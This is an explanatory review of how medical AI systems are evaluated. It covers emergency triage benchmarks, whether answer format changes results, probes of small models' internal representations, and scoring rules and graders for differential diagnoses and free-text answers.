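Results for the emergencies changed far more than the averages did. The next table shows how often each system under-triaged the emergencies. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two LLM judges whose counts differed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's message, free text | Six models, patient's message, one letter |
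|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 50.0% is close to Ramaswamy's 51.6% only by coincidence. ChatGPT Health failed mostly on asthma when it had to answer with a letter, while a large share of the six models' free-text failures came from a ketoacidosis case that ChatGPT Health always got right. It is fairer to compare the six models with ChatGPT Health on the same baseline variants, where it under-triaged one of the four.

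The two studies got opposite results partly because the earlier one changed several things at once. Its plain messages had neither a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) nor an answer format, and some left out measurements. The title of an early version of the paper said that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The current title says "not only model capability", and Fraile Navarro's team now accept that natural conversation does not generally fix triage failures.

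Extra instructions can also change scores. In a single run, the team told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the highest figure in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, 15 points lower than when it was simply required to choose a letter.

### Conditional advice

The ketoacidosis case without blood tests shows how free-text answers lose marks. The patient is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty, urinating a lot and slightly nauseous. Models typically answered that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today. They added that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they often marked this answer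 as C. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

Part of the problem is that the scale has no level for "today". Advice to be seen within hours is more urgent than C and less urgent than D, so neither letter matches it.

A single letter also cannot express conditional advice. Suppose two men send this message, one with dangerous ketone levels and one with normal readings. The advice would send the first to the emergency department and the second to a doctor later that day, which is reasonable for both. But if the judge converts the advice to a single letter, C will look not urgent enough for the first man and D will look too urgent for the second.

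Giving full credit for the condition would cause the opposite error. Cautious medical advice nearly always mentions going to hospital if things get worse, so a judge that counted every such line as D would find emergency advice in almost every answer. A conditional plan also works only if the patient has a meter, uses it properly and acts on the result. A possible compromise is to credit a check the patient can do immediately but not a general warning about getting worse.

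A keyword search found conditional advice in 60% of the 720 free-text answers and in 34 of the 48 about emergencies, and 37% of all the answers included at least one question for the patient. In the ketoacidosis case, the models' answers included requests for a glucose reading, which the test had removed. A man with known diabetes could usually measure his own glucose, but the symptom-only version omits the reading, and D is still the only correct level.

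Conditional advice does not explain the results for the symptom-only asthma case, which most models also under-triaged when they had to choose a letter. Either the models misjudged that patient or the reference answer, D, is too strict.

### A physician checks the judges

To check whether the LLM judges had misread the answers, a physician on Fraile Navarro's team labelled 24 of them without seeing the judges' labels. The sample included many hard cases by design, and the judges agreed with each other on only 13 of the 24, compared with 88.5% of all the free-text answers. The physician's label matched at least one judge's in 14 of 23 cases and both judges' in 4.

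The physician then returned to 15 disputed answers and assessed separately what the model had recommended and what the patient should do. The physician agreed with at least one judge about the model's recommendation in all 15 cases, and with both judges in 10. But the physician's own choice of care fell within Ramaswamy's accepted levels in only 6. Most of the remaining dispute was therefore about the right care rather than what the model had recommended. The physician also disagreed with the D label for asthma, which accounts for 28 of the original 33 failures, and rated 20 of 23 answers as safe.

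One co-author's opinion on a small, difficult sample cannot overturn the benchmark's labels, and agreeing with at least one of two judges is easy when the judges disagree with each other. But the original labels also have a weakness, because Ramaswamy's three physicians, who agreed closely, all co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Clinicians who work separately may agree much less. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians rated psychiatric cases on a similar four-level scale, and pairs chose the same level only 63% of the time. Psychiatric urgency is probably harder to judge than asthma, so clinicians may disagree less about Ramaswamy's cases.

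### Other systems and other cases

Having to choose a letter cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's poor result on the emergencies, because not every system fails them under that constraint. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite results for OpenEvidence, an AI medical tool that under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies on the same benchmark, all in the versions without measurements. The model behind ChatGPT Health, a small version of GPT-5, or the way OpenAI had set it up must have contributed.

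Their own experiment is also evidence against a simple rule that one format is safer. They gave 15 chatbots detailed messages based on 112 psychiatric vignettes. In one condition, the chatbots saw definitions of the four levels and chose a letter. In the other, they wrote one sentence about what to do next and when, and an LLM judge converted the sentence to a level. Accuracy was 53.2% with letters and 58.9% with sentences, and the chatbots recognised 94.4% and 96.2% of the emergencies, respectively. In nearly all the errors with letters, the chatbots chose more urgent care than the case required.

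Free text may have done better here because the prompt asked for a time frame and allowed only one sentence, which left little room for a conditional plan. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in other ways, including whether they mentioned triage. The judge seems adequate, since two people who coded 240 of the sentences agreed with it 82% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%).

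### Looking inside small models

The behavioural studies cannot show whether requiring a letter answer changes a model's assessment of the patient or only how the model turns that assessment into an answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by examining three small open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. The models read the 60 patient messages twice, once with instructions to choose a letter at the end and once without.

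The direction of the effect again depended on the model. Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with letters and 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, but the difference could be due to chance. With the original wording and forced letters, Gemma 3 12B again scored 81.7%, level with the six much larger models in the other study. This suggests that the 60 vignettes do not distinguish strong models from weak ones well.

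A model represents each word or part of a word it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether D was among the correct levels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 over the words of the case for all three models. This held in both formats, so the case's urgency could be read from the numbers in either one.

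They then examined the point just before the answer begins, where the model must choose a letter. The classifier's score with letters fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen. The team had also identified a few internal signals that respond to medical text, which were active while the models read the case but inactive at this point. In both Gemma models, signals tied to the answer instructions made up more than 91% of the direct influence the team could measure on the letters. The researchers conclude that the format effect probably arises near answer selection, when the model maps its representation of the case onto an option.

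This fits the behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The models process text from left to right and the answer instructions came after the case, so the instructions could not have changed how the models represented the case. Similar scores over the case were therefore almost guaranteed. The classifier's score later fell in free text too, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the fall alone cannot explain why the formats produce different answers. It may do more harm when the model answers with a letter, because the model must choose an answer at once, whereas in free text it can return to the case as it writes. The clearest difference between the formats was in which signals were most active just before the answer, and in the Gemma models the two sets barely overlapped.

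The smaller Gemma scored lower with letters mostly because of the original layout of the answer list. It often chose B where C was correct. When the researchers changed which letter stood for which triage level, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, nearly as high as in free text. The same change slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

Conditional answers did not cause the gaps in these small models. Both judges found that only 4 of the larger Gemma's 60 free-text answers gave no firm recommendation, and all 4 counted as correct under the four-level scoring. A physician judged 3 of them appropriate, but criticised another model answer, about the symptom-only asthma case, for hedging when the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

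A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. When the researchers suppressed or amplified signals linked to the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so they have not shown that these signals cause the effect. They also studied only 60 cases and three small models, none of which was part of the original dispute. They next plan to copy a model's internal state from one format into the other just before it answers, and see whether the answer changes.

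## Asking for a differential diagnosis and scoring it

To test whether a model can form a differential diagnosis, a tester has to ask for the whole list of possible diseases rather than a single one. The tester then needs a rule for deciding which of two lists is better. The choice of rule matters because common rules can rank the same two lists in opposite orders.

### What a single answer leaves out

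Suppose two models both answer "pulmonary embolism" for the woman with the swollen calf, but only one could, if asked, name sensible alternatives such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a torn aorta. A single-answer question gives both full marks. It also can't distinguish a model that ranks embolism far ahead of everything else from one that nearly chose pneumonia.

The most serious drawback of asking "What is the most likely diagnosis?" is that it can't test whether a model would think of unlikely conditions that a doctor must still rule out. For this patient, a torn aorta is one of those conditions, and it will never be the right answer to that question.

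A wrong single answer can also hide whether the model considered the correct diagnosis. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* describes a small test of ChatGPT-3.5 on 40 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model first listed about seven possible diagnoses per case and included the correct one in 17 cases. When asked to narrow each list to the most likely diagnosis, it chose the correct one in 11 of those cases and dropped it in 6. Scoring only the final answers would treat those 6 cases the same as the 23 in which the correct diagnosis never came up. The difference matters to a doctor who uses a model as a source of ideas. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, but any single-answer test has the same limitation.

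### Two lists and several scoring rules

Suppose a panel of doctors agrees that a good differential for this woman contains pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, pneumothorax and aortic dissection. These four conditions are the reference list, and embolism is what she turns out to have. Two models produce these lists:

- **List X:** pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, pneumothorax
- **List Y:** pneumonia, muscle strain, pericarditis, pneumothorax, pulmonary embolism, heart attack, panic attack, rib fracture, aortic dissection, asthma

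Top-k accuracy depends only on whether the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. Recall is the share of the reference list that the model named, and precision is the share of the model's entries that are on the reference list. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over all cases of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct diagnosis, with a case scored as zero if the model left that diagnosis out. Exact matching gives no credit for a partly right list.

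| Rule | List X | List Y | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | pass | fail | X |
| Top-5 | pass | pass | tie |
| Recall | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% | Y |
| Precision | 3/3 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% | X |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/1 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | X |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | tie |

A model can raise its recall by listing more conditions, and its precision by listing only the one most likely to be correct. Testers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). X scores 0.86 and Y scores 0.57.

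X wins under most of these rules despite omitting the torn aorta. If it had omitted pneumonia instead, every score in the table would be the same. None of the rules accounts for how much harm an omission could do.

Precision also counts Y's "heart attack" entry as an error, like its "panic attack" entry, because the panel listed neither. Another panel might well have included heart attack. Precision therefore measures agreement with one panel's list, which can be quite different from the share of entries that make sense.

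The problem is worse when the only reference is the patient's final diagnosis. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* covers 392 published cases, for each of which three older models listed about ten diagnoses. Physicians accepted 823 of the 11,698 entries as correct, a precision of 7%. The highest possible precision was about 10%, because each case had only one correct diagnosis. Top-k accuracy is more informative here. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis first in 54.6% of the cases and somewhere in its list in 86.7%.

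### A select-all test of the differential

All-or-nothing credit produced a result that made the news in April 2026. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching vignettes published online by the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette presents a case in order, with select-all-that-apply questions about the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis, the treatment and some miscellaneous topics.

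The researchers gave the models these questions as the manual presents them, along with the earlier part of each case. They ran every case three times, which produced 16,254 responses. Medical students then matched each free-text reply to the manual's fixed options, with one student marking each reply. A reply got full credit only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones.

Overall accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the model, but failure rates on the differential questions were often above 0.80. HealthDay (2026) reported that these rates exceeded 0.80 in all the models, compared with less than 0.40 for the final diagnosis. In a statement that HealthDay quoted, Rao said that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". However, each question had a fixed set of correct options, so the questions were not open-ended in the usual sense.

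The scoring rule could produce a failure rate this high on its own. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so the model fails 80% of such questions. To get 80% of them right, it would have to judge about 98% of the options correctly. With only five options, the same 85% would give a perfect answer 44% of the time. A type of question with more options can therefore have a much higher failure rate even if the model is equally good at it. Real errors are not independent, since they tend to bunch together on hard cases, and this leaves more questions with no error at all. But the calculation shows why a failure rate of 0.80 need not mean that most of the differential was wrong.

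Rao and colleagues' accuracy figures seem to include partial credit. In their regression, accuracy on differential questions was only 8 points below accuracy on questions about tests, and 21 points below accuracy on the final diagnosis. If accuracy counted only perfect answers, the gap between differential questions and the final diagnosis would have to be more than 40 points to fit the failure rates that HealthDay reported.

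### The PrIME-LLM score

The study's summary score, called PrIME-LLM, points the same way. The researchers plot a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on the five spokes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the enclosed area by that of a perfect pentagon. If r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies in the order of the spokes, this works out as

score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁)/5

The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78. If it had got 20% on the differential and 100% on everything else, it would have scored (3 + 0.4)/5 = 0.68. To reach 0.78, it must have earned at least 45% of the credit for the differential, and more if it was less than perfect elsewhere.

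Rao and colleagues recommend PrIME-LLM because it rewards balanced performance and separates models more widely than accuracy does, with scores ranging from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of that wider separation comes from how the score is calculated. A model with the same accuracy in all five areas gets a score equal to the square of that accuracy, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

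The order of the spokes also affects the score. A model with 60% accuracy on two spokes and 100% on the other three would score 0.71 if the two weak spokes are adjacent and 0.68 if they are not. Reporting the five accuracies separately would be more useful to a hospital than reporting the pentagon's area.

The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off to compare the base models. The models they classed as reasoning-optimised still averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the others, so turning those settings on might have raised some scores. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are also older than those with the best MedQA scores. The 0.80 is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model can do with reasoning turned on.

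### Do models settle too early?

Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while language models settle prematurely on a single answer. If so, most of the models' errors should be omissions. A model that settled on embolism would leave out the other correct options but would rarely add wrong ones. A model that ticked nearly everything would fail just as often, but by adding wrong options, so the failure rate does not show which kind of error a model makes. Counting omitted and added options separately would test the conclusion without running the models again.

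Even a clear pattern of omissions could have another cause. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models select-all questions on subjects such as news, law and toxic comments, none of which required a diagnosis. The best model, o3, got only 41.8% of the questions exactly right, although its precision was 87.5% and its recall 81.2%. Most models chose too few options. Xu and colleagues suspect that this comes from training and testing on single-answer questions. When they told three models how many options were correct, average exact-match accuracy rose from 33% to 54%. People without expert knowledge scored 18% on these questions, so the format is hard for humans too.

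When models can list any number of diagnoses, they tend to list too many, which is almost the opposite of settling on a diagnosis too early. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests them on emergency department visits, using only what was known at admission. Models without special training named between 1.8 and 6 diagnoses per visit, while the reference averaged about 1.4. Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of the reference diagnoses that the early evidence supported, but its precision was only 17%. An experienced clinician working from the same records also listed too many, naming 2.6 per visit with 68% recall and 20% precision.

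A long list can still be narrow. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* reports on lists of diagnoses from Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 for 104 cases. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 of the diagnoses in a list came from the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, which roughly means the same body system. Only 1.2 to 1.4 came from the chapter that contained the final diagnosis. The models may have narrowed their lists to the wrong body system early. But symptoms often point to one system, and a sensible doctor's list might cluster in the same way.

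The timing of the questions may more simply explain part of the gap that Rao and colleagues found. In their vignettes, the differential comes near the start and the final diagnosis comes after the test results, when the case should be easier for anyone. They did not test people, so nobody knows how large the gap would be for doctors. The models may still be settling on a diagnosis too early, but a convincing test of that would have to track how a model's list changes as new findings arrive.

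### One letter, one name or a ranked list

Exam questions allow a more direct comparison of formats. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested 15 models in three formats: choosing an option, giving a single short answer, and listing all possible answers from most to least likely. An LLM judge marked the short answers and looked for the correct answer in the lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 58.7% with options, 49.2% with a short answer and 68.5% with a list. The researchers conclude that models can often produce the correct answer but fail to select it.

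These averages are not a fair comparison because they come from different sets of questions. The researchers used all the questions for multiple choice, but for short answers and lists they used only those that GPT-4.1 mini had classified as usable without their options. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on each set.

| Question set | Questions with options → without | Choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
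|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 → 1,233 | 94.3% | 54.7% | 78.5% |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 → 2,180 | 18.8% | 44.8% | 48.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 → 2,086 | 44.9% | 44.5% | 67.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 818 → 736 | 76.7% | 52.7% | 76.5% |

The screening removed nearly two thirds of the MedMCQA questions but only 3% of those in MedQA. The 18.8% for MedMCQA is also very hard to believe, since random guessing among four options would give about 25%. None of the 15 models reached 25% on that set with the basic prompt, whereas the best model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored 83.8%. The most likely cause of the low scores is a faulty answer key or marking program.

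Without MedMCQA, Gemini's averages become 72.0% with multiple choice, 50.7% with a short answer and 74.1% with a list. The list's lead over multiple choice shrinks from 10 points to 2, and the drop from multiple choice to short answers grows from 9 points to 21. Taveekitworachai and colleagues report that about half of their models scored more than 3 points higher with short answers than with multiple choice. The MedMCQA scores probably account for many of those cases.

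MedQA gives the fairest comparison, because nearly all its questions appear in every format. There, Gemini lost 40 points when it had to give a short answer and recovered 24 of them when it could give a list. It seems natural to credit the extra chances, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini's mean reciprocal rank on MedQA was 0.709. Let p be the share of questions with the correct answer first on the list. A correct answer lower down earns at most half a mark, so

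0.709 ≤ p + (0.785 − p)/2

which means that p is at least 0.63. The first entry on Gemini's list was right at least 63% of the time, while its only answer in the short format was right 55% of the time.

Marking probably explains some of this difference. The list prompt required each entry to contain only the answer, but the short-answer prompt did not. The judge had instructions to reject answers that were too long or repeated the same diagnosis in different words, so some correct short answers may have failed for these reasons. A tester who compares a list with a single answer should ask for only the answer in both prompts, and report how often the first entry in the list is correct.

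### Lists that are too long

Gemini's lists averaged 3.4 entries, so it did not get its score by naming every possible diagnosis. Other models came closer to doing that, such as MedGemma 4B, which averaged 95 entries.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained small models to produce lists, rewarding them if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. One model, Qwen3 4B, scored 71.6%, which the researchers describe as competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its lists averaged 801 entries, and its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.41, against Gemini's 0.59. Much of the extra length in such lists was repetition, and no doctor could use a differential with hundreds of entries.

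The researchers then tried a penalty for length. They multiplied the reward for a correct list by

max(0, 1 − 0.3(L − 1))

where L is the number of entries. A list of two keeps 70% of its reward, a list of four keeps 10%, and a list of five or more gets nothing. The average list from m1, a medical model, fell from 773 entries to 1.2, and the share of lists with the correct answer fell from 66% to 33%. The penalty had nearly abolished the list. A simple cap is better for testing. If the tester asks for up to five diagnoses and ignores everything after the fifth, a model gains nothing by continuing.

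These ranked lists are also not quite differentials, because many exam questions ask for a treatment or a mechanism, and the judge looked only for the one keyed answer. To measure the effect of using a single key, the researchers re-marked one trained model's lists on 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had noted every valid answer. In 43 cases, about 4% of the questions, a list that had failed contained an answer the experts considered valid. The true number may be higher, because the re-marking program counted only answers with exactly the same wording.

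### Ranked lists on journal cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences are closer to the real task than exam questions are. In 2023, Kanjee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 of them and scored its lists of possible diagnoses on a five-point scale developed by Bond and colleagues. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, 3 if it includes something related that might have helped, 2 if it includes only something related but unhelpful, and 1 if it includes nothing related.

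*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 302 cases, including the original 70. It tested AMIE, a Google model adapted for diagnosis, and 20 doctors with a general internal medicine background. For each case, two doctors each wrote a list unaided. One then revised their list using web searches and reference works, and the other used AMIE.

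| List from | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The top-ten comparison looks unfair to the doctors, because AMIE was prompted to give ten diagnoses and to include many different possibilities, while the doctors could stop after three and typically gave six. McDuff and colleagues therefore cut AMIE's list for each case to the length of the doctors' lists, and report that it still scored 59.4%. This is slightly more than it scored with all ten entries. Cutting a list can't add a correct diagnosis, so the two figures probably come from different marks or ways of averaging. Better evidence that AMIE was ahead is that it put the correct diagnosis first nearly twice as often as the unaided doctors, which list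 length doesn't affect. The doctors also had access to images and tables that AMIE did not.

These percentages do not apply to ordinary patients, and scores from different collections of cases are not comparable. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 75 cases from the same hospital series. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and somewhere in its list in 68%. On the 392 published case reports described earlier, the figures were 54.6% and 86.7%. The choice of cases probably explains most of the difference.

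### Who writes the reference list

Scoring top-k accuracy on journal cases requires only the published diagnosis, but judging whether a list is broad enough requires a second list to compare it with. In McDuff and colleagues' study, a single specialist wrote that list for each case, naming five to ten conditions after reading the full report, including the final diagnosis and the expert's discussion. The same specialist then compared the other lists with it to judge how comprehensive they were. AMIE's list got the top mark, for containing every reasonable candidate, in 55% of cases.

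This method relies on one person's opinion and on hindsight. A specialist who knows how the case ended may leave out a condition that any careful doctor would have considered on the first day. The problem grows when others turn such lists into a fixed answer key, as *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) does with the 302 cases. Models may submit up to seven diagnoses, and any diagnosis outside the human-written list lowers their precision, however reasonable it is.

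The physicians who discuss these cases in the journal are another possible source of a reference list. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues report that these physicians named an average of 16.8 diagnoses per case, compared with 15.5 for GPT-4 and 30 for GPT-3.5. A physician teaching an audience has good reason to mention some conditions only to explain why they don't fit. If a model gave five diagnoses and all of them were on a list of about 17, its recall would be only about 30%.

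Hospital records have the opposite bias. The reference diagnoses in *EarlyDx* are those that the hospital eventually coded for billing. If a doctor suspected a torn aorta and ruled it out with a scan, the reference list doesn't include it. This partly explains the clinician's low precision. Someone who named 2.6 diagnoses per visit, including all 1.4 on the reference list, would have had a precision of about 54%, not 20%.

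*EarlyDx* also reports results for a model trained for the study, which named only about 1.2 diagnoses per visit and had the best precision and F1 score in the comparison. The model is probably good at predicting which diagnoses a hospital will code. But its training rewarded it for leaving out conditions that doctors consider and then rule out, which would be bad practice in an emergency department.

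### Scoring dangerous omissions

A reference list can mark some conditions as dangerous to miss. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes missing such conditions the main consideration in its five-point scale for differentials. A list gets 1 if it omits a critical diagnosis, or a dangerous condition that resembles the likely one, despite evidence available at that point in the case. It gets 2 if it includes a relevant diagnosis but is seriously misordered or omits an important alternative. The marker must ignore what doctors learned later and must not penalise a defensible list just because the eventual diagnosis was not ranked first.

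If the panel had marked the torn aorta as dangerous to miss, List X would get 1 on this scale. List Y would probably get 2, since it includes the torn aorta but ranks a muscle strain above the embolism. That reverses the ranking given by precision, reciprocal rank and F1. Neither list is good, but leaving out the torn aorta is more dangerous than ranking the embolism too low.

A model could exploit this scale by naming every deadly cause of chest pain for every patient with chest pain. A cap on the length of the list makes this less effective, because each far-fetched emergency then takes the place of a more likely diagnosis. The panel also needs a reason in the vignette for each condition it marks as dangerous. Otherwise it will penalise models for leaving out conditions that no sensible doctor would pursue.

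Clinicians can also rate the lists directly. In one experiment in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), two dermatology residents rated lists for 40 patients without knowing which system had written them. They judged whether each of the first five diagnoses was appropriate given the case information, even if the diagnosis was not in the patient's record. They also judged whether the list omitted a severe or urgent diagnosis, and a senior dermatologist settled disagreements. This avoids penalising reasonable alternatives, but only severe diagnoses documented for the case could count as omissions, so a list would not be penalised for leaving out one that the original doctors had also missed.

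One measure from that experiment counts a case as a success if at least one of the first k diagnoses is appropriate, which is too lenient for comparing differentials. List Y would pass at k = 1 because its first diagnosis, pneumonia, is reasonable, even though it ranks the embolism fifth.

For the woman with the swollen calf, a tester could ask for up to five diagnoses, one per line and most likely first, and then ask separately which unlikely conditions a doctor should still rule out urgently. Two questions are better than one because a single ranking cannot show both likelihood and danger. At least two clinicians should write the reference answers from the vignette alone, before they see any model's list. The tester can then report how often the correct diagnosis came first, how often it was in the top five, what share of the dangerous conditions the model named, and how many conditions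 it listed for the second question.

All of these figures depend on deciding when two names refer to the same condition. If a model writes "acute coronary syndrome" where the panel wrote "heart attack", a strict marker could reject a broader term that most doctors would find useful. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give partial credit for closely related diagnoses in *H-DDx*, and found that ordinary top-k scores understate what models get right. Even in McDuff and colleagues' study, the specialists marked 54% of AMIE's lists as including the correct diagnosis, but recorded a position for that diagnosis in 59%.

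## Grading free-text diagnoses reliably

Scoring an open-ended test requires deciding whether answers such as "a clot in the lung" and "pulmonary embolism" are the same diagnosis. That decision can affect the score more than the choice of model. Fang's team raised GPT-5-mini's score by 26 points by letting an LLM judge reconsider the answers that text matching had rejected. A tester therefore needs to write the marking rule before seeing any results, choose a grader, check its marks against those of clinicians, leave the grader unchanged afterwards, and publish its error rate.

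### What counts as the same diagnosis

The correct answer for the woman with the swollen calf is pulmonary embolism. The table shows how a tester might mark some other answers, with a middle category for near misses.

| Answer | Relation to the correct diagnosis | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "PE" or "a clot in the lung" | Synonym | Same |
| "Pulmonary embolism from a clot in the leg" | More specific, and the case supports the detail | Same |
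| "Septic pulmonary embolism" | More specific, but the case points away from the detail | Different |
| "Venous thromboembolism" | Broader category, which includes clots in the leg | Close |
| "Deep vein thrombosis" | Cause | Close |
| "Pulmonary infarction" | Complication | Close |
| "Pulmonary embolism or pneumonia" | Two answers where the question asked for one | Different |

These marks depend mainly on whether a doctor who believed the answer would look for an ordinary clot in her lungs and treat it. A septic embolism is an infected clot that needs antibiotics, and she has no fever. A doctor who thought she had only a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the leg, would prescribe much the same blood thinner but might send her home without a scan. Pulmonary infarction is the death of lung tissue, usually because a clot has cut off its blood supply, so that answer describes the damage but not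 the clot.

A workable rule is to count a broader term as a near miss only if every condition it covers needs the same urgent treatment. "Stroke" does not qualify, because it covers both a blocked artery in the brain and a burst one, and a clot-dissolving drug that helps with the first can kill a patient with the second.

With three marks, a tester can report a strict score that counts only "same" and a lenient score that also counts "close". If two models swap ranks between the two scores, their ranking depends on whether "close" answers count as correct.

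Published rules differ on these borderline answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, told their judge to pass any answer containing at least as much information as the key, so "Labrador" passes when the key is "dog", but not the reverse. This rule sensibly rejects "venous thromboembolism" but could pass "septic pulmonary embolism". Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had physicians reject any answer that was too vague or contained a factual error, which would rule out both.

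Other rules leave much more to the grader. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), physicians counted a list as a match if it was clinically relevant and could lead to appropriate treatment. "Deep vein thrombosis" might well pass under that rule. In a 2023 version of their study, McDuff and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2 the predicted and true diagnoses and asked whether the prediction was correct, yes or no, without defining "correct".

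No general rule will settle every case, so the tester should add a dozen or so borderline examples to the grader's instructions, each with a mark and a reason. A good source is a trial run in which two clinicians separately mark perhaps 50 answers, discuss the ones they disagree on, and turn those into examples. The tester should leave these examples out of the later check on the grader, because its instructions already include their marks.

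### Text matching and disease codes

The simplest grader is a program that searches the model's answer for the words of the reference diagnosis. A more elaborate one converts both diagnoses to codes from the International Classification of Diseases and compares the codes. For example, pulmonary embolism has the category I26 in the American version of the tenth revision.

| Answer | Mark under the rule above | Contains "pulmonary embolism" | Code in category I26 |
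|---|---|---|---|
| "A clot in the lung" | Same | No | Yes |
| "Septic pulmonary embolism" | Different | Yes | Yes |
| "Pulmonary infarction" | Close | No | Yes |
| "Deep vein thrombosis" | Close | No | No |
| "Pneumonia, as pulmonary embolism is unlikely" | Different | Yes | No |

Text matching gets the first and last answers wrong. Comparing diagnosis codes grades those two correctly but still accepts the infected clot, because the classification groups it with ordinary clots. Requiring the full code to match would exclude the infected clot, but it would be too strict because full codes also specify whether an embolism strains the right side of the heart, and the vignette doesn't include that information.

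Looser measures of similarity are also unreliable for grading. Nananukul and Kejriwal calculated what share of the answer key's words each free-text answer contained, giving rare words more weight. The average overlap was 71% for answers their LLM judge had accepted and 21% for those it had rejected. But a randomly chosen accepted answer had a higher overlap than a randomly chosen rejected one only about 84% of the time.

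Diagnosis codes in hospital records can be too specific to serve as an exact answer key when the available data are incomplete. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) planned to count how many of about 14,400 coded diagnoses from 1,000 hospital admissions each model predicted. They gave up on exact matching because the records lacked patients' earlier diagnoses, medication and heart tracings. Without these, no model could have told whether some conditions were acute or chronic, or detected certain heart rhythm problems.

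They used an LLM judge instead. For each coded diagnosis, the judge decided whether a doctor could infer it from the record and, if so, whether the model had found it. A related disease that the data could not distinguish from the coded one also counted as a hit. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a hit rate of 97.4%.

That figure is hard to interpret. The main prompt was to list as many diagnoses as possible, and wrong ones carried no penalty. The judge also excluded from the calculation any diagnoses it classified as impossible to infer, so a judge that excludes more of the hard ones will produce a higher hit rate for the same answers.

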